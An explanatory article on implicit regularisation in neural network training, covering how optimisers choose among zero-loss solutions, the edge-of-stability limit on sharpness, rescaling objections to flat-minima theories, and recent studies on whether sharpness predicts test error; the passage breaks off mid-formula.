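# Implicit regularisation and the width of minima: what the choice of optimiser changes in a trained network

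## Why training has to choose among networks that fit the data equally well

Implicit regularisation, or implicit bias, is the tendency of a training procedure to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well, when no term in the training objective favours them. A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights, and a large network can have billions of them. Training lowers the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on a fixed set of examples. Training methods are called optimisers. The basic one, gradient descent, repeatedly computes the gradient, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a little the opposite way. The learning rate scales each move. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes the gradient on a small random batch of examples at every step. Adam,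 a common default, also divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients.

Large networks have infinitely many minima, settings of the weights at which the training loss is as low as it gets nearby. Networks at different minima can compute different functions, so the choice of optimiser can affect what a network learns as well as how fast it trains. A long-held explanation of why trained networks generalise, meaning that they perform well on new data from the same distribution as the training data, is that training tends to find wide minima and that networks at wide minima generalise. A minimum is wide if the weights can move some distance from it before the loss rises noticeably. Researchers have been arguing over both claims for some thirty years.

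### Large networks can fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 images for training, and replaced every training label with a random one. An image-recognition network with 1.65 million weights, trained by SGD with the same settings as for the true labels, still reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training images. Its accuracy on test images was 9.78 per cent, about chance. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100 per cent in training, but classified 85.75 per cent of the test images correctly. Random labels lengthened training only by a small constant factor. The networks also fitted images of pure noise.

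A short theorem in the same paper explains why weights that do this exist. A two-layer network with 2n + d weights can produce any outputs on n examples of d numbers each. For the CIFAR-10 images, cropped as in the experiment, that is about 102,000 weights, a sixteenth of the number in the experiment's network.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains why the random-label result is a problem for classical statistical learning theory. The theory guarantees a small gap between training error and error on new data when the training procedure can return only a limited range of functions. SGD fitted random labels, so the range it reaches is not limited in this way, even in practice. Explicit regularisation, meaning deliberate measures against overfitting, explains little of the networks' accuracy on new data. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues,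 penalising large weights and randomly cropping the training images together raised test accuracy from 85.75 to 89.05 per cent, a useful gain but much smaller than the unregularised network's lead over chance. A good fit to the data therefore does not determine which function the network learns. That must also depend on the architecture, the starting weights, the optimiser, or some mix of these.

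### One data point and two optimisers

Two weights are enough to watch an optimiser settle it. Take the linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and a single training example, the input x = (2, 1) with the label y = 5. With squared error the loss is

L(w) = ½(2w₁ + w₂ − 5)²,

and it is zero everywhere on the line 2w₁ + w₂ = 5.

The gradient is (2w₁ + w₂ − 5) · (2, 1), so it is always a multiple of (2, 1). Gradient descent from (0, 0) with learning rate 0.1 goes to (1, 0.5), then (1.5, 0.75), then (1.75, 0.875). It halves the remaining distance at each step and converges to (2, 1).

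Sign descent keeps only the sign of each component of the gradient and moves every weight by the same amount. Starting from (0, 0) with steps of 1/3, it raises the prediction by 1 per step and reaches (5/3, 5/3) after five steps. This is Adam without its memory of past gradients. Adam would end at the same point here because the gradient on the first weight is always twice the gradient on the second, and Adam's division cancels that factor of two.

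Both solutions have zero loss, but at the new input (1, −1), gradient descent's weights (2, 1) predict 1 and sign descent's weights (5/3, 5/3) predict 0. The training data does not favour either prediction. Gradient descent's prediction is correct if the labels come from the rule 2x₁ + x₂, and sign descent's is correct if they come from 5/3 times the sum of the inputs.

The gradient-descent result holds for every linear model with at least as many weights as examples. Each update is a combination of training inputs, so weights that start at zero remain one. Zhang and colleagues show that only one such combination fits the labels, and that it is the zero-loss solution of smallest Euclidean length. More generally, *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) states that gradient descent with very small steps ends at the zero-loss weights nearest to its starting point. Sign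 descent, in the example, instead minimises the size of the largest weight, which is 5/3, compared with 2 for gradient descent.

The two answers also preserve different information about the data. The weights (2, 1) reproduce the training input exactly, while (5/3, 5/3) preserves only the signs of its components. Habani, Refael and Lindenbaum (2026) report a similar contrast in neural networks in *Which Optimizer Leaks Most?*. The conditions that SGD-trained weights satisfy in the limit contain enough detail to reconstruct training examples in practice. When Adam's bias concerns the largest coordinate, the optimiser-dependent part of those conditions encodes only which coordinates are largest and their signs.

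Zhang and colleagues concluded that small weights explain only a very small part of why a model predicts well. They tested this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, using the zero-loss solution with the shortest weight vector in a linear-type model. On raw pixels, the vector had length about 220 and the test error was 1.2 per cent. After a wavelet transform of the images, the length rose to 390 and the error fell to 0.6 per cent.

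Different optimisers also produce different deep networks on real data, though less cleanly. In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) trained four architectures to forecast the volatility of American shares, each with SGD, Adam and Muon, a newer optimiser that treats each layer's weights as a matrix. All three optimisers started from identical weights and received identical batches. In eleven of twelve comparisons, networks trained with different optimisers differed from each other 1.3 to 7.8 times more than repeated runs of either optimiser did. Their predictions differed by 5 to 17 per cent of the typical forecast error, while the sizes of their errors differed by less than 0.7 per cent of it. The team tuned the learning rate and weight decay separately for each pairing of architecture and optimiser, so the study compares whole training recipes rather than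 optimisers alone. The task is also very noisy (a simple linear forecaster had the lowest error of all), which leaves unusual room for networks with equal error to make different predictions.

### Curvature, width and the learning rate

Discussions of width use the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions. At a minimum, a move of length r along a direction with eigenvalue λ raises the loss by about ½λr². The width of the minimum is how far the weights can move before the loss rises noticeably, and sharpness is the opposite. Most studies measure sharpness by the largest eigenvalue, which describes the steepest direction, or by the trace, the sum of all the eigenvalues, which is proportional to the average rise over random directions. A minimum with only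 a few steep directions can be sharp by the largest eigenvalue but ordinary by the trace.

In the two-weight example the Hessian has rows (4, 2) and (2, 1). Its eigenvalues are 5, along the direction (2, 1), and 0, along the line of zero loss, and its trace is 5. The Hessian depends on the training input but not on the weights, so it is the same at (2, 1), (5/3, 5/3) and every other point on the line. These minima are therefore equally wide, although they compute different functions. Zhang and colleagues make the same observation for linear models in general. An optimiser can have an implicit bias even when the minima do not differ in width. In deep networks the Hessian does change from one minimum to another, so width may matter there.

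The learning rate puts a limit on sharpness, and a parabola is enough to derive it. Let L(w) = ½a(w − w\*)², with curvature a and lowest point w\*. The slope at w is a(w − w\*), so a step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives

w_new − w\* = (1 − ηa)(w − w\*).

Each step multiplies the distance from the lowest point by 1 − ηa. The distance shrinks if that factor lies between −1 and 1, which for positive curvature a means a < 2/η. If a exceeds 2/η, the weight jumps back and forth across the valley and lands farther from the lowest point each time. The two-weight example has curvature 5, so the learning rate must be below 0.4. At η = 0.3 the prediction error goes −5, 2.5, −1.25 and shrinks towards zero; at η = 0.5 it goes −5, 7.5, −11.25 and keeps growing. With more weights, the same calculation applies along each eigenvector, so gradient descent with learning rate η cannot settle into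 a minimum whose largest eigenvalue is above 2/η. This limit does not depend on random noise.

Networks tend to train at that limit. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) tracked the largest eigenvalue during full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the examples at every step. The eigenvalue rose to 2/η and then stayed close to it, while the loss fluctuated from step to step but fell over longer periods. They named this regime the edge of stability. In one run, they trained with η = 2/200 until the eigenvalue reached 200, then cut the rate to 2/300. The eigenvalue immediately began to rise again and stopped at the new limit of 300. When they trained a standard image network with extremely small steps, the eigenvalue rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6.

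Full-batch gradient descent drifts towards sharper regions until the learning rate limits it, which complicates the idea that training favours wide minima. Under SGD, sharpness (the largest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian) does not level off at a fixed value, though large steps and small batches keep it lower. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) compared a broad family of optimisers on one problem and found that loss and sharpness followed nearly the same course under all of them until they came near the edge of stability, where the courses diverged. Cohen and colleagues expressly made no claim that sharpness is related to generalisation.

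Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is designed to find wide minima. It minimises the largest value of L(w + δ) over all displacements δ no longer than a chosen radius ρ, rather than the loss at the current weights w. In practice, it approximates the worst point by taking one step uphill and computes the gradient there. In the two-weight example, the worst loss within radius ρ is 2.5ρ² at every zero-loss point, so SAM's objective does not favour any of them.

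### The original case for wide minima

The argument that width should help on new data goes back to 1994. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* started from the principle of minimum description length, which says that the best model is the one that gives the shortest total description of the model and its errors. Describing a network means specifying its weights, but only to the precision that matters. If a weight can vary by ±Δ without pushing the training error above a tolerance, doubling Δ saves one bit. Up to an additive constant, all the weights together take −Σ log₂ Δ bits, which is minus the logarithm of the volume of the box in which they can move. A wide minimum has a large box and therefore a short description, so by this principle the network is simple and should overfit little.

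They turned the bit count into a penalty and added it to the training error. In one experiment, networks learned from 200 examples to classify noisy points as left or right of a line. The lowest possible error was 9.27 per cent. Ten networks trained without the penalty exceeded this minimum by 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points. Ten trained with the penalty, from the same starting weights, exceeded it by at most 0.25 points. The penalised networks also ended with only one working hidden unit and ignored the irrelevant coordinate. Because the penalty was explicit, the experiment doesn't show which minima ordinary training reaches. It does suggest that, in very small networks, searching for wide minima produces both lower test error and a simpler function.

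The weak step in the argument is from a short description to good predictions. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that links the simplicity of an individual function to generalisation in the way that classical theory links the simplicity of a whole class. The length of a description also depends on the code, and changing the code can make a long description short. The PAC-Bayes bounds, a modern relative of the bit count, are theorems that limit the expected error of a network with random noise in its weights. The limit depends on the information needed to specify those noisy weights relative to a distribution fixed in advance. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the bounds give useful numbers only when the networks that fit the data happen to be compressible under that distribution, which is an assumption about the learning problem.

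Interest in width revived with large-batch training. Engineers wanted larger batches because many processors can share the work, but they had found that test accuracy suffered. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, used Adam to train each of six networks five times with batches of 256 examples and five times with batches of a tenth of the training set, until the loss stopped improving. They measured sharpness as the largest rise in loss they could find within a small box around the final weights, expressed as a percentage of one plus the loss at the centre.

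| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits (MNIST) | 98.03% | 97.81% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, speech (TIMIT) | 64.02% | 59.45% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.04% | 77.26% | 28.6 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.24% | 87.26% | 8.7 | 925 |
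| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.58% | 46.45% | 29.9 | 259 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.08% | 57.81% | 12.8 | 422 |

Large batches gave sharper minima and worse test accuracy in all six cases. Keskar and colleagues attribute this to gradients from large batches being too steady to knock the weights out of a narrow basin, as the noisier gradients from small batches can. Their second experiment is consistent with this explanation. They trained a network with small batches for 100 passes through the data, saved a copy after each pass, and continued training each copy with large batches. Copies from early in training ended in sharp minima and were less accurate, while later copies ended in wider minima and were more accurate, which suggests that the small batches had by then found a wide region.

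Still, batch size changes several things at once. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) describes later work that traced the accuracy gap to the smaller number of weight updates in large-batch training and closed it by adjusting that number. In the lecture slides *Implicit Regularization and Bayesian Inference*, Grosse (2022) adds that batch normalisation, which Keskar and colleagues used in their networks, rescales a layer's signals by statistics of the current batch and regularises more strongly when batches are small. Grosse also presents a derivation by Smith and colleagues in which small-batch noise acts, on average, like a penalty on the spread of the gradients across examples. The penalty's strength grows with the learning rate and falls with the batch size. When Smith and colleagues added this penalty explicitly to the loss, small batches no longer had an advantage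 in test accuracy. This result supports a role for noise, but it supports a role for width only to the extent that the spread of the gradients tracks the Hessian.

The most awkward evidence is in an appendix to Keskar and colleagues' own paper. When they randomly distorted the training images to add variety, the large-batch deep network scored 90.26 per cent on CIFAR-10, against 89.82 for the small-batch one, and 65.88 on CIFAR-100, against 63.05. The large-batch minima stayed sharp, with sharpness values of 469 and 271 on the table's scale.

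### Three claims and three kinds of property

"Training finds wide minima and that is why networks generalise" runs several claims together, and they need different evidence:

- Training prefers wide minima.
- Wide minima generalise.
- Width reflects the kind of function that the network has learned.

Any one of these could hold without the others. The limit of 2/η applies to sharpness whatever happens to test error. Wide minima might generalise even if ordinary training did not tend to reach them, in which case SAM would help and plain SGD would succeed for some other reason. Width might track how smooth a function is, or how few features it uses, on tasks where neither lowers test error. Grosse raises a related worry, that the Hessian is connected to several other matrices, including the one that describes how sensitive the outputs are to small changes. A correlation between sharpness and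 test error could really reflect a link between test error and one of those matrices.

An optimiser might affect three kinds of property. The first is test error. The second is function structure, which means the kind of function the network learned and how the network represents it. This includes the function's smoothness, the features the network uses, their number and rank, and the function's behaviour away from the training data. The third is how the weights respond to later changes, such as further training on a new task, rounding to fewer digits, or the removal of some weights.

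Even in a model with two weights, solutions with the same test error can behave differently in later training. If all future inputs are multiples of (2, 1), the weights (2, 1) and (5/3, 5/3) give identical test error, although they define different functions. The Hessian is also the same at both solutions. Suppose gradient descent then trains only on a second example, with input (1, −1) and label 0. The weights (5/3, 5/3) already fit this example and do not change. The weights (2, 1) move to (1.5, 1.5), which lowers the prediction for the original example from 5 to 4.5.

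The width of a minimum is measured by how much the training loss rises when the weights are moved slightly. Whether width is also related to test error or to the structure of the learned function is an empirical question. It is a delicate one because scaling one layer up and the next one down changes the Hessian without changing any of the network's outputs.

Researchers also disagree about how much implicit bias has to explain. Vardi presents it as a key factor in generalisation, arguing that most solutions that fit the data would do badly on new data, and that gradient-based training tends to find ones that do well. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, regard the optimiser as a second-order correction to a bias that the architecture has before training. Their position is close to the volume hypothesis, which holds that almost any search would find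 a good solution because good solutions fill most of the space. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, attribute generalisation partly to structure in the data. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, think the field has focused too much on test error, and that the choice of optimiser determines qualitative properties of the solution, such as how sparse it is and how readily it forgets.

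## Does sharpness predict the test error of image classifiers?

Test error depends only on the function that a network computes, while sharpness also depends on which weights compute it. A network with two weights shows how much sharpness can vary while the function stays the same. The network is f(x) = a·relu(bx), where relu, the rectifier used in most image networks, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Its only training example is x = 1 with label 1. For positive weights the prediction is ab and the loss is ½(ab − 1)², so every pair with ab = 1 is a minimum. All these pairs compute the same function, which returns positive inputs unchanged and gives zero for the rest.

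At such a minimum the Hessian has rows (b², 1) and (1, a²). Its eigenvalues are 0 and a² + b², so its trace is also a² + b². The trace is 2 at the weights (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1), so sharpness differs about fiftyfold even though both pairs of weights give the same predictions. The difference does affect training, because under the 2/η limit gradient descent can stay at (1, 1) with any learning rate below 1, but at (10, 0.1) only with one below about 0.02.

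### What rescaling proves

Multiplying one layer of a rectifier network by a positive number and dividing the next layer by it leaves the network's function unchanged. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) proved that this rescaling can make the largest Hessian eigenvalue arbitrarily large at any minimum where the Hessian is non-zero. In deeper networks, the same rescaling can raise many eigenvalues at once, so defining a wide minimum as one with only a few steep directions doesn't help much.

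Other definitions of width fail in other ways. One defines width as the volume of the connected region around a minimum where the loss stays within some tolerance. In the two-weight network, this region is a strip along the curve ab = 1. The strip gets thinner as a grows, but so slowly that its area is infinite. Dinh and colleagues show that, in a one-hidden-layer rectifier network, the volume is also infinite at every minimum where neither layer's weights are all zero, so all these minima are equally wide by this definition.

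Keskar and colleagues measured sharpness as the largest rise in loss within a small distance of the minimum. Such measures are unreliable because rescaling can make a layer's weights so small that a move within that distance sets them to zero. From (a, b) = (10, 0.1), a move of length 0.1 can set b to zero and raise the loss to 0.5, whereas no move of that length from (1, 1) raises it above about 0.01. Dinh and colleagues could not find a similar problem with a variant that searches only a random subset of directions.

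A rescaled copy of a network generalises exactly as well as the original, so the rescaling theorems show that sharp minima can generalise, but not that wide minima can fail to. In the two-weight network, a² + b² is never less than 2ab, which is 2, so no rescaling can push the trace below 2. Someone who accepts all of these theorems can therefore still believe that a wide minimum is enough for good generalisation, or that ordinary training never reaches the lopsided copies. Refuting the first belief requires networks that are as flat as possible and still only memorise, and theorists have since found some.

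Dinh and colleagues also show that changing the parametrisation, meaning the rule that turns weights into a function, can make minima flatter as well as sharper. On its own this is a weak objection, because the claim about width concerns the weights that people actually train. But one of their examples, weight normalisation, is a common training technique. It replaces a weight vector w by s·v/‖v‖ and trains the scale s and the vector v. The length of v has no effect on the output, and doubling v divides the curvature with respect to v by four. Batch normalisation has a similar effect on the weights that feed into it. In networks with such layers, which include many image classifiers, a bad solution can look wide in those weights because they are large, which weakens the reply to the rescaling objection.

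### Measures that rescaling leaves alone

The usual repair is adaptive sharpness, which lets each weight move in proportion to its own size. In its worst-case form it is

S(w) = max [L(w + δ) − L(w)], over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ρ|wᵢ| for every weight i.

A radius of ρ = 0.1 lets every weight change by up to 10 per cent. In the two-weight network, the prediction can then reach 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21, and the loss can rise by 0.022. This is true at (1, 1), (10, 0.1) and every other minimum, because the result depends only on the percentage changes. The average-case form multiplies each diagonal entry of the Hessian by the square of its weight and adds the results, which gives a²b² + b²a² = 2 at every minimum.

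Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) give a short version of the general proof in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*. Suppose that multiplying each weight by some factor cᵢ never changes the function the network computes. The permitted range of each weight scales by the same factor, so every permitted move δ from the old weights has a counterpart cδ from the new ones that ends at the same function. The largest rise in loss is therefore the same. The argument also covers batch normalisation and, to a close approximation, the layers of a transformer, the architecture behind most language models and many recent image models.

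Two other measures of this kind matter for the later evidence. Relative flatness, due to Petzka and colleagues, is computed from a single layer, usually the last one, which turns the network's final features into a score for each class. It combines that layer's Hessian with products of its weights. A low value means a flat solution, despite the measure's name. The Fisher–Rao norm, due to Liang and colleagues, multiplies each weight by the gradient of the loss with respect to it. The sum of these products is the rate at which the loss would change if all the weights grew in proportion. Multiplying a layer by c divides its gradient by c, so the products stay the same.

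### Confidence makes a classifier look flat

These repairs don't address a second problem, which is specific to classifiers. An image classifier produces a score for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Training usually minimises cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. Once a network classifies every training image correctly, training can still lower this loss by multiplying all the scores by a constant greater than one. This moves the probabilities of the correct classes towards one but doesn't change the predicted classes or the test error.

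Adaptive sharpness can fall as a classifier's weights grow, even if its decisions stay the same. For a two-class linear classifier with one weight and one training example, average-case adaptive sharpness is proportional to m²p(1 − p), where m is the score by which the right class leads and p is the resulting probability. At m = 5, p is 0.993 and the expression equals 0.166. Doubling the weight gives m = 10 and p = 0.99995, and the expression drops to 0.0045, about 37 times lower, without changing the classifier's decisions. Andriushchenko and colleagues demonstrate the effect in linear models, where adaptive sharpness keeps falling towards zero after the training error has reached zero.

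Tsuzuku and colleagues proposed logit normalisation, which removes the overall scale by dividing each image's scores by their standard deviation across the classes before computing the loss. The scores (4, 0, −4) and (8, 0, −8) both become (1.22, 0, −1.22), so multiplying the final layer by a constant no longer changes the loss. Without such a correction, anything that lowers a network's confidence on its training images can make it look sharper, including harder data, fewer training steps and most forms of regularisation.

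### The evidence turns in 2023

Before 2023, the evidence from trained networks mostly suggested that sharpness predicts test error. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) accepts that sharp minima can generalise in principle but argues that sharpness and test error are closely correlated in practice. It cites a large comparison by Jiang and colleagues, who tested more than 40 measures of complexity and found that those based on sharpness predicted generalisation best. That comparison used small images and convolutional networks without the shortcut connections of modern ones. Dziugaite and colleagues had also criticised its protocol, because a good average across experiments can hide settings in which a measure fails.

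Andriushchenko and colleagues tested whether sharpness predicts test error in modern settings when the measure is unaffected by rescaling. They considered a strong hypothesis, that sharpness correlates closely with test error, and a weak one, that the flattest networks generalise well even if some sharp ones do too. They compared only networks with the same architecture and measured sharpness on the same unaltered training images, because changing the architecture or the images changes the loss surface. (Their comparison therefore doesn't cover minima from datasets of different sizes, which *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) studies through their volume.) Their main measure was worst-case adaptive sharpness averaged over batches of 256 images, with and without logit normalisation.

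Each comparison was summarised with Kendall's rank correlation. This is the share of network pairs in which the sharper network has the higher test error, minus the share in which it does not. A value of 1 means sharpness ranks the networks perfectly by test error, 0 means it does no better than chance, and −1 means the ranking is exactly backwards.

The largest networks trained from scratch that Andriushchenko and colleagues studied were 56 vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Steiner and colleagues had trained them on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, with different amounts of data augmentation (random changes to the training images), weight decay (a pull on the weights towards zero) and dropout or a related method that randomly disables parts of the network. Their test errors varied widely, from 21.8 to 37.2 per cent, but the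 correlations between sharpness and test error were close to zero or negative. Logit-normalised sharpness clearly separated the networks trained with random disabling from those trained without it, but the two groups did not show a matching difference in test error. Without the normalisation, the flattest networks tended to have the highest test error. Networks that had first trained on a larger version of ImageNet generalised much better than those trained from scratch, yet were as sharp or sharper.

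Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 ResNet-18 convolutional networks and 200 small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, and kept only those with at most 1 per cent training error. They did this to address the objection that large transformers rarely reach a true minimum, since nobody trains them until the training error is zero. They varied the learning rate, the radius of SAM, the augmentation, and mixup, which trains on blends of two images. They also tried twelve definitions of sharpness.

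Among ResNets trained with the same augmentation and mixup settings, sharpness correlated strongly with higher test error. This correlation did not hold across groups with different settings, and the overall rank correlations reported for ResNets were 0.30 and −0.36. The sharper network of a pair therefore had the higher test error 65 per cent of the time in the first case and 32 per cent in the second. The vision transformers showed no strong positive correlation even within a group, and their overall correlation without logit normalisation was −0.68. Many of them had the same test error although their sharpness differed by a factor of ten.

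This explains how earlier studies could correctly find a solid correlation in their own networks. Varying mainly the learning rate and batch size keeps the networks inside a single group. The learning rate is also the most likely reason for the correlation within that group. Networks trained with larger learning rates ended at lower adaptive sharpness, much as the limit of 2/η would suggest for ordinary sharpness. A larger learning rate often improves test accuracy too when a ResNet is trained from scratch, so flatness and accuracy rise together.

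After fine-tuning, flatter networks can have higher test error. Andriushchenko and colleagues examined CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and 71 copies of it that another team had fine-tuned on ImageNet with randomly chosen settings. Sharpness did not identify the copies with the lowest error on ordinary ImageNet test images. On sketches, artistic renditions and deliberately difficult photographs, flatter networks consistently did worse. Large learning rates lowered the sharpness, but they also moved the copies furthest from CLIP's original features, which came from a much broader dataset and coped better with unusual images.

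They also studied 50 copies of the language model BERT that differed only in their random seed. On one set of unusual sentence pairs, the copies' error ranged from 45 to 95 per cent, but no correlation between error and sharpness exceeded 0.04. Neither the strong nor the weak hypothesis held in any setting they studied.

A simple model suggests that no single definition of sharpness will predict test error for all data. The network is a weighted sum of its inputs in which each coefficient βᵢ is a product uᵢvᵢ of two weights. For suitably standardised data and a particular choice of scaling, average-case adaptive sharpness is the sum of the absolute values |βᵢ|, and worst-case adaptive sharpness is the largest of them. For the coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the sums are 1 and 2, so the first solution is flatter by the average-case measure. The largest entries are 1 and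 0.5, so the second is flatter by the worst-case measure. Which solution predicts better depends on whether the true rule uses few inputs or many. Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 such networks on a task where 90 per cent of the true coefficients were zero. Even the measure suited to that task had a correlation of only about 0.8 with test error. In this model, sharpness describes the structure of the function, and it helps predict test error only when that structure suits the task.

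### Regularised networks that are sharper and better

The main claim of *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) is that sharpness reflects how complicated a function the network has learned, and that some tasks need a complicated function.

They first tested this on two rings of points, one inside the other, with a small network trained to tell them apart. Earlier work by Huang and colleagues had linked sharp minima to memorisation, and the team reproduced this by randomising some of the labels. The boundary between the classes became tight and ragged, and both the Fisher–Rao norm and relative flatness rose. They then left the labels alone and moved the rings closer together, training 100 networks at each distance. Every network classified all the training and test points correctly, but the minima were sharper when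 the rings were closer, so a network can be sharper without having memorised anything. The networks trained on randomised labels were sharper still, by orders of magnitude when measured by relative flatness.

The experiments on real images used ResNet-18 and VGG19, an older convolutional design. Each was trained under six recipes: no regularisation, weight decay or augmentation, each with and without SAM. Ten random seeds, two batch sizes and two learning rates gave 240 minima for each architecture on CIFAR-10. For each seed, the networks under all six recipes started from the same weights and received the data in the same order. With a batch size of 256 and a learning rate of 0.001, the ResNet-18 averages were as follows.

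| Recipe | Test accuracy | Calibration error | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative flatness (high = sharp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 72.0% | 0.186 | 0.032 | 35 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 0.174 | 0.065 | 60 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 0.108 | 0.107 | 75 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 80.2% | 0.096 | 0.127 | 89 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 0.077 | 3.94 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 0.014 | 5.57 | 4,971 |

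Calibration error is the typical gap between a network's stated confidence and how often it is right. Accuracy rises with sharpness throughout the table. The sharper networks also performed better on blurred, noisy or compressed images, and their predictions varied less between random seeds. Two baseline networks disagreed on 28 per cent of test images, compared with 7 per cent for two networks trained with augmentation and SAM.

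SAM is the odd case because it is designed to find flat minima. Mason-Williams and colleagues suggest that it makes a network robust in the directions that matter without making it flat by other measures. When they varied SAM's radius, the best network (83.5 per cent accuracy, radius 0.25) had a Fisher–Rao norm of 8.7, about 270 times the baseline's. The largest radius, 0.5, raised the norm to 14.8 and cut accuracy to 62.9 per cent. The smallest, 0.0025, gave networks slightly flatter and slightly better than the baseline.

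The relationship also has exceptions across architectures and datasets, in which the flatter network was more accurate. SAM made a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 sharper and slightly less accurate. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, SAM made a pretrained ResNet-18 somewhat flatter and raised its accuracy from 50.3 to 53.7 per cent. Weight decay at the higher learning rate made VGG19 much sharper and lowered its accuracy.

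Among the unregularised networks, by contrast, flatter minima went with higher test accuracy, in line with the traditional view and with what Andriushchenko and colleagues found within their groups of ResNets. Across the four combinations of batch size and learning rate, the baseline ResNet-18 reached test accuracies of 72.0, 76.7, 83.8 and 85.0 per cent, with relative flatness of 34.6, 27.9, 16.6 and 8.8 respectively (lower values are flatter). Changing the learning rate moves accuracy and flatness in the same direction, but adding augmentation moves them in opposite directions, so the sign of the correlation in a mixed collection of networks depends on what the experimenter varied.

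### Could lower confidence explain the sharper networks?

Regularisation generally stops a network from becoming certain about its training images, and a less certain network looks sharper. The table fits this explanation very well, since calibration error falls at every step down it while both measures of sharpness rise. Part of that fall reflects better accuracy, so the best comparison is one where accuracy hardly changes. On CIFAR-100, weight decay left the accuracy of ResNet-18 about the same (52.1 per cent with it, 53.0 without) but cut the calibration error from 0.220 to 0.099. If all of that error was overconfidence, the average confidence on test images fell from about 75 to 62 per cent. Meanwhile, the Fisher–Rao norm tripled and relative flatness rose from 32 to 137.

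The networks also fitted their training data to different degrees. Training accuracy, calculated by adding the reported gap between training and test accuracy to the test accuracy, was 100 per cent for the baseline, 99 per cent with augmentation and about 98 per cent with augmentation and SAM, but only about 65 per cent for SAM with a radius of 0.5. That last network had not finished learning its training set, so its high Fisher–Rao norm is weak evidence about the minimum it might have reached.

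Mason-Williams and colleagues only partly control for this. They trained all their vision networks for the same 100 passes through the data, which does not equalise training loss, and they did not use logit normalisation. They did match training loss in a separate experiment, where small networks learned to reproduce mathematical surfaces. At a loss of 300, sharpness was 20 to 50 for networks learning the two most awkward surfaces and 5 to 10 for those learning three milder ones. This shows that the target function can affect sharpness at equal loss. But these networks predicted numbers under squared error, so they had no class confidence that could vary, and the result does not carry over to classifiers.

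The ring experiment has the same gap. All the networks trained for 300 passes. When the rings are close together, a network needs a steeper function to reach the same confidence, so after equal training its function may be steeper, its predictions less confident, or both. A steeper function would be a real difference in structure, while lower confidence could disappear with more training.

Their best evidence against a pure confidence effect comes from CIFAR-10 with random labels. Networks trained on true labels and networks trained on entirely random ones both fitted their own labels perfectly, and their training losses differed by less than 10 per cent. Relative flatness was 33.7 with true labels and 47.1 with random labels, a rise of 40 per cent. The Fisher–Rao norm rose from 0.03 to 283, but that figure is misleading because the team measured sharpness on the original labels, and the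 networks trained on random labels were not at a minimum of that loss. Relative flatness avoids this problem because, under cross-entropy, the last-layer Hessian depends on the predicted probabilities and not on the labels. The difference in relative flatness is real but small beside the 140-fold rise in the table.

But confidence can't fully explain why sharpness fails as a predictor, because Andriushchenko and colleagues normalised the logits and still found an unreliable correlation with test error. Correcting for confidence matters more for the claim that regularised networks have learned more complicated functions. To support that claim, one would have to train networks with the different recipes to the same loss, or normalise their logits, and still find the large differences.

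### Training a network to stay sharp

All these studies measure sharpness after training, whereas Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) intervened on it in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*. They began with grokking, in which a network fits its training examples perfectly but starts to do well on new ones only much later. In a small transformer that learned arithmetic with remainders, the relative flatness measure, which is lower for flatter minima, stayed high during memorisation and dropped sharply around when the network began to generalise.

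To test whether the drop matters, they subtracted a multiple of relative flatness from the training loss, so that training rewarded sharp solutions. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet trained this way throughout stayed at about 60 per cent validation accuracy, compared with a best of about 78. A vision transformer on a 100-class subset of ImageNet stayed at about 38 per cent, compared with 43. When they removed the extra term partway through training, accuracy recovered, and on CIFAR-10 the measured value of relative flatness fell from 2,210 to 1.9. They conclude that relative flatness is necessary for generalisation but don't claim that it is sufficient, and they note that encouraging flatter minima does not improve accuracy much.

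An intervention is normally better evidence than a correlation, but this one changes more than flatness. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, writes out the quantity that the extra term pushes up. For one image it is

‖W‖² · ‖h‖² · (1 − Σp²),

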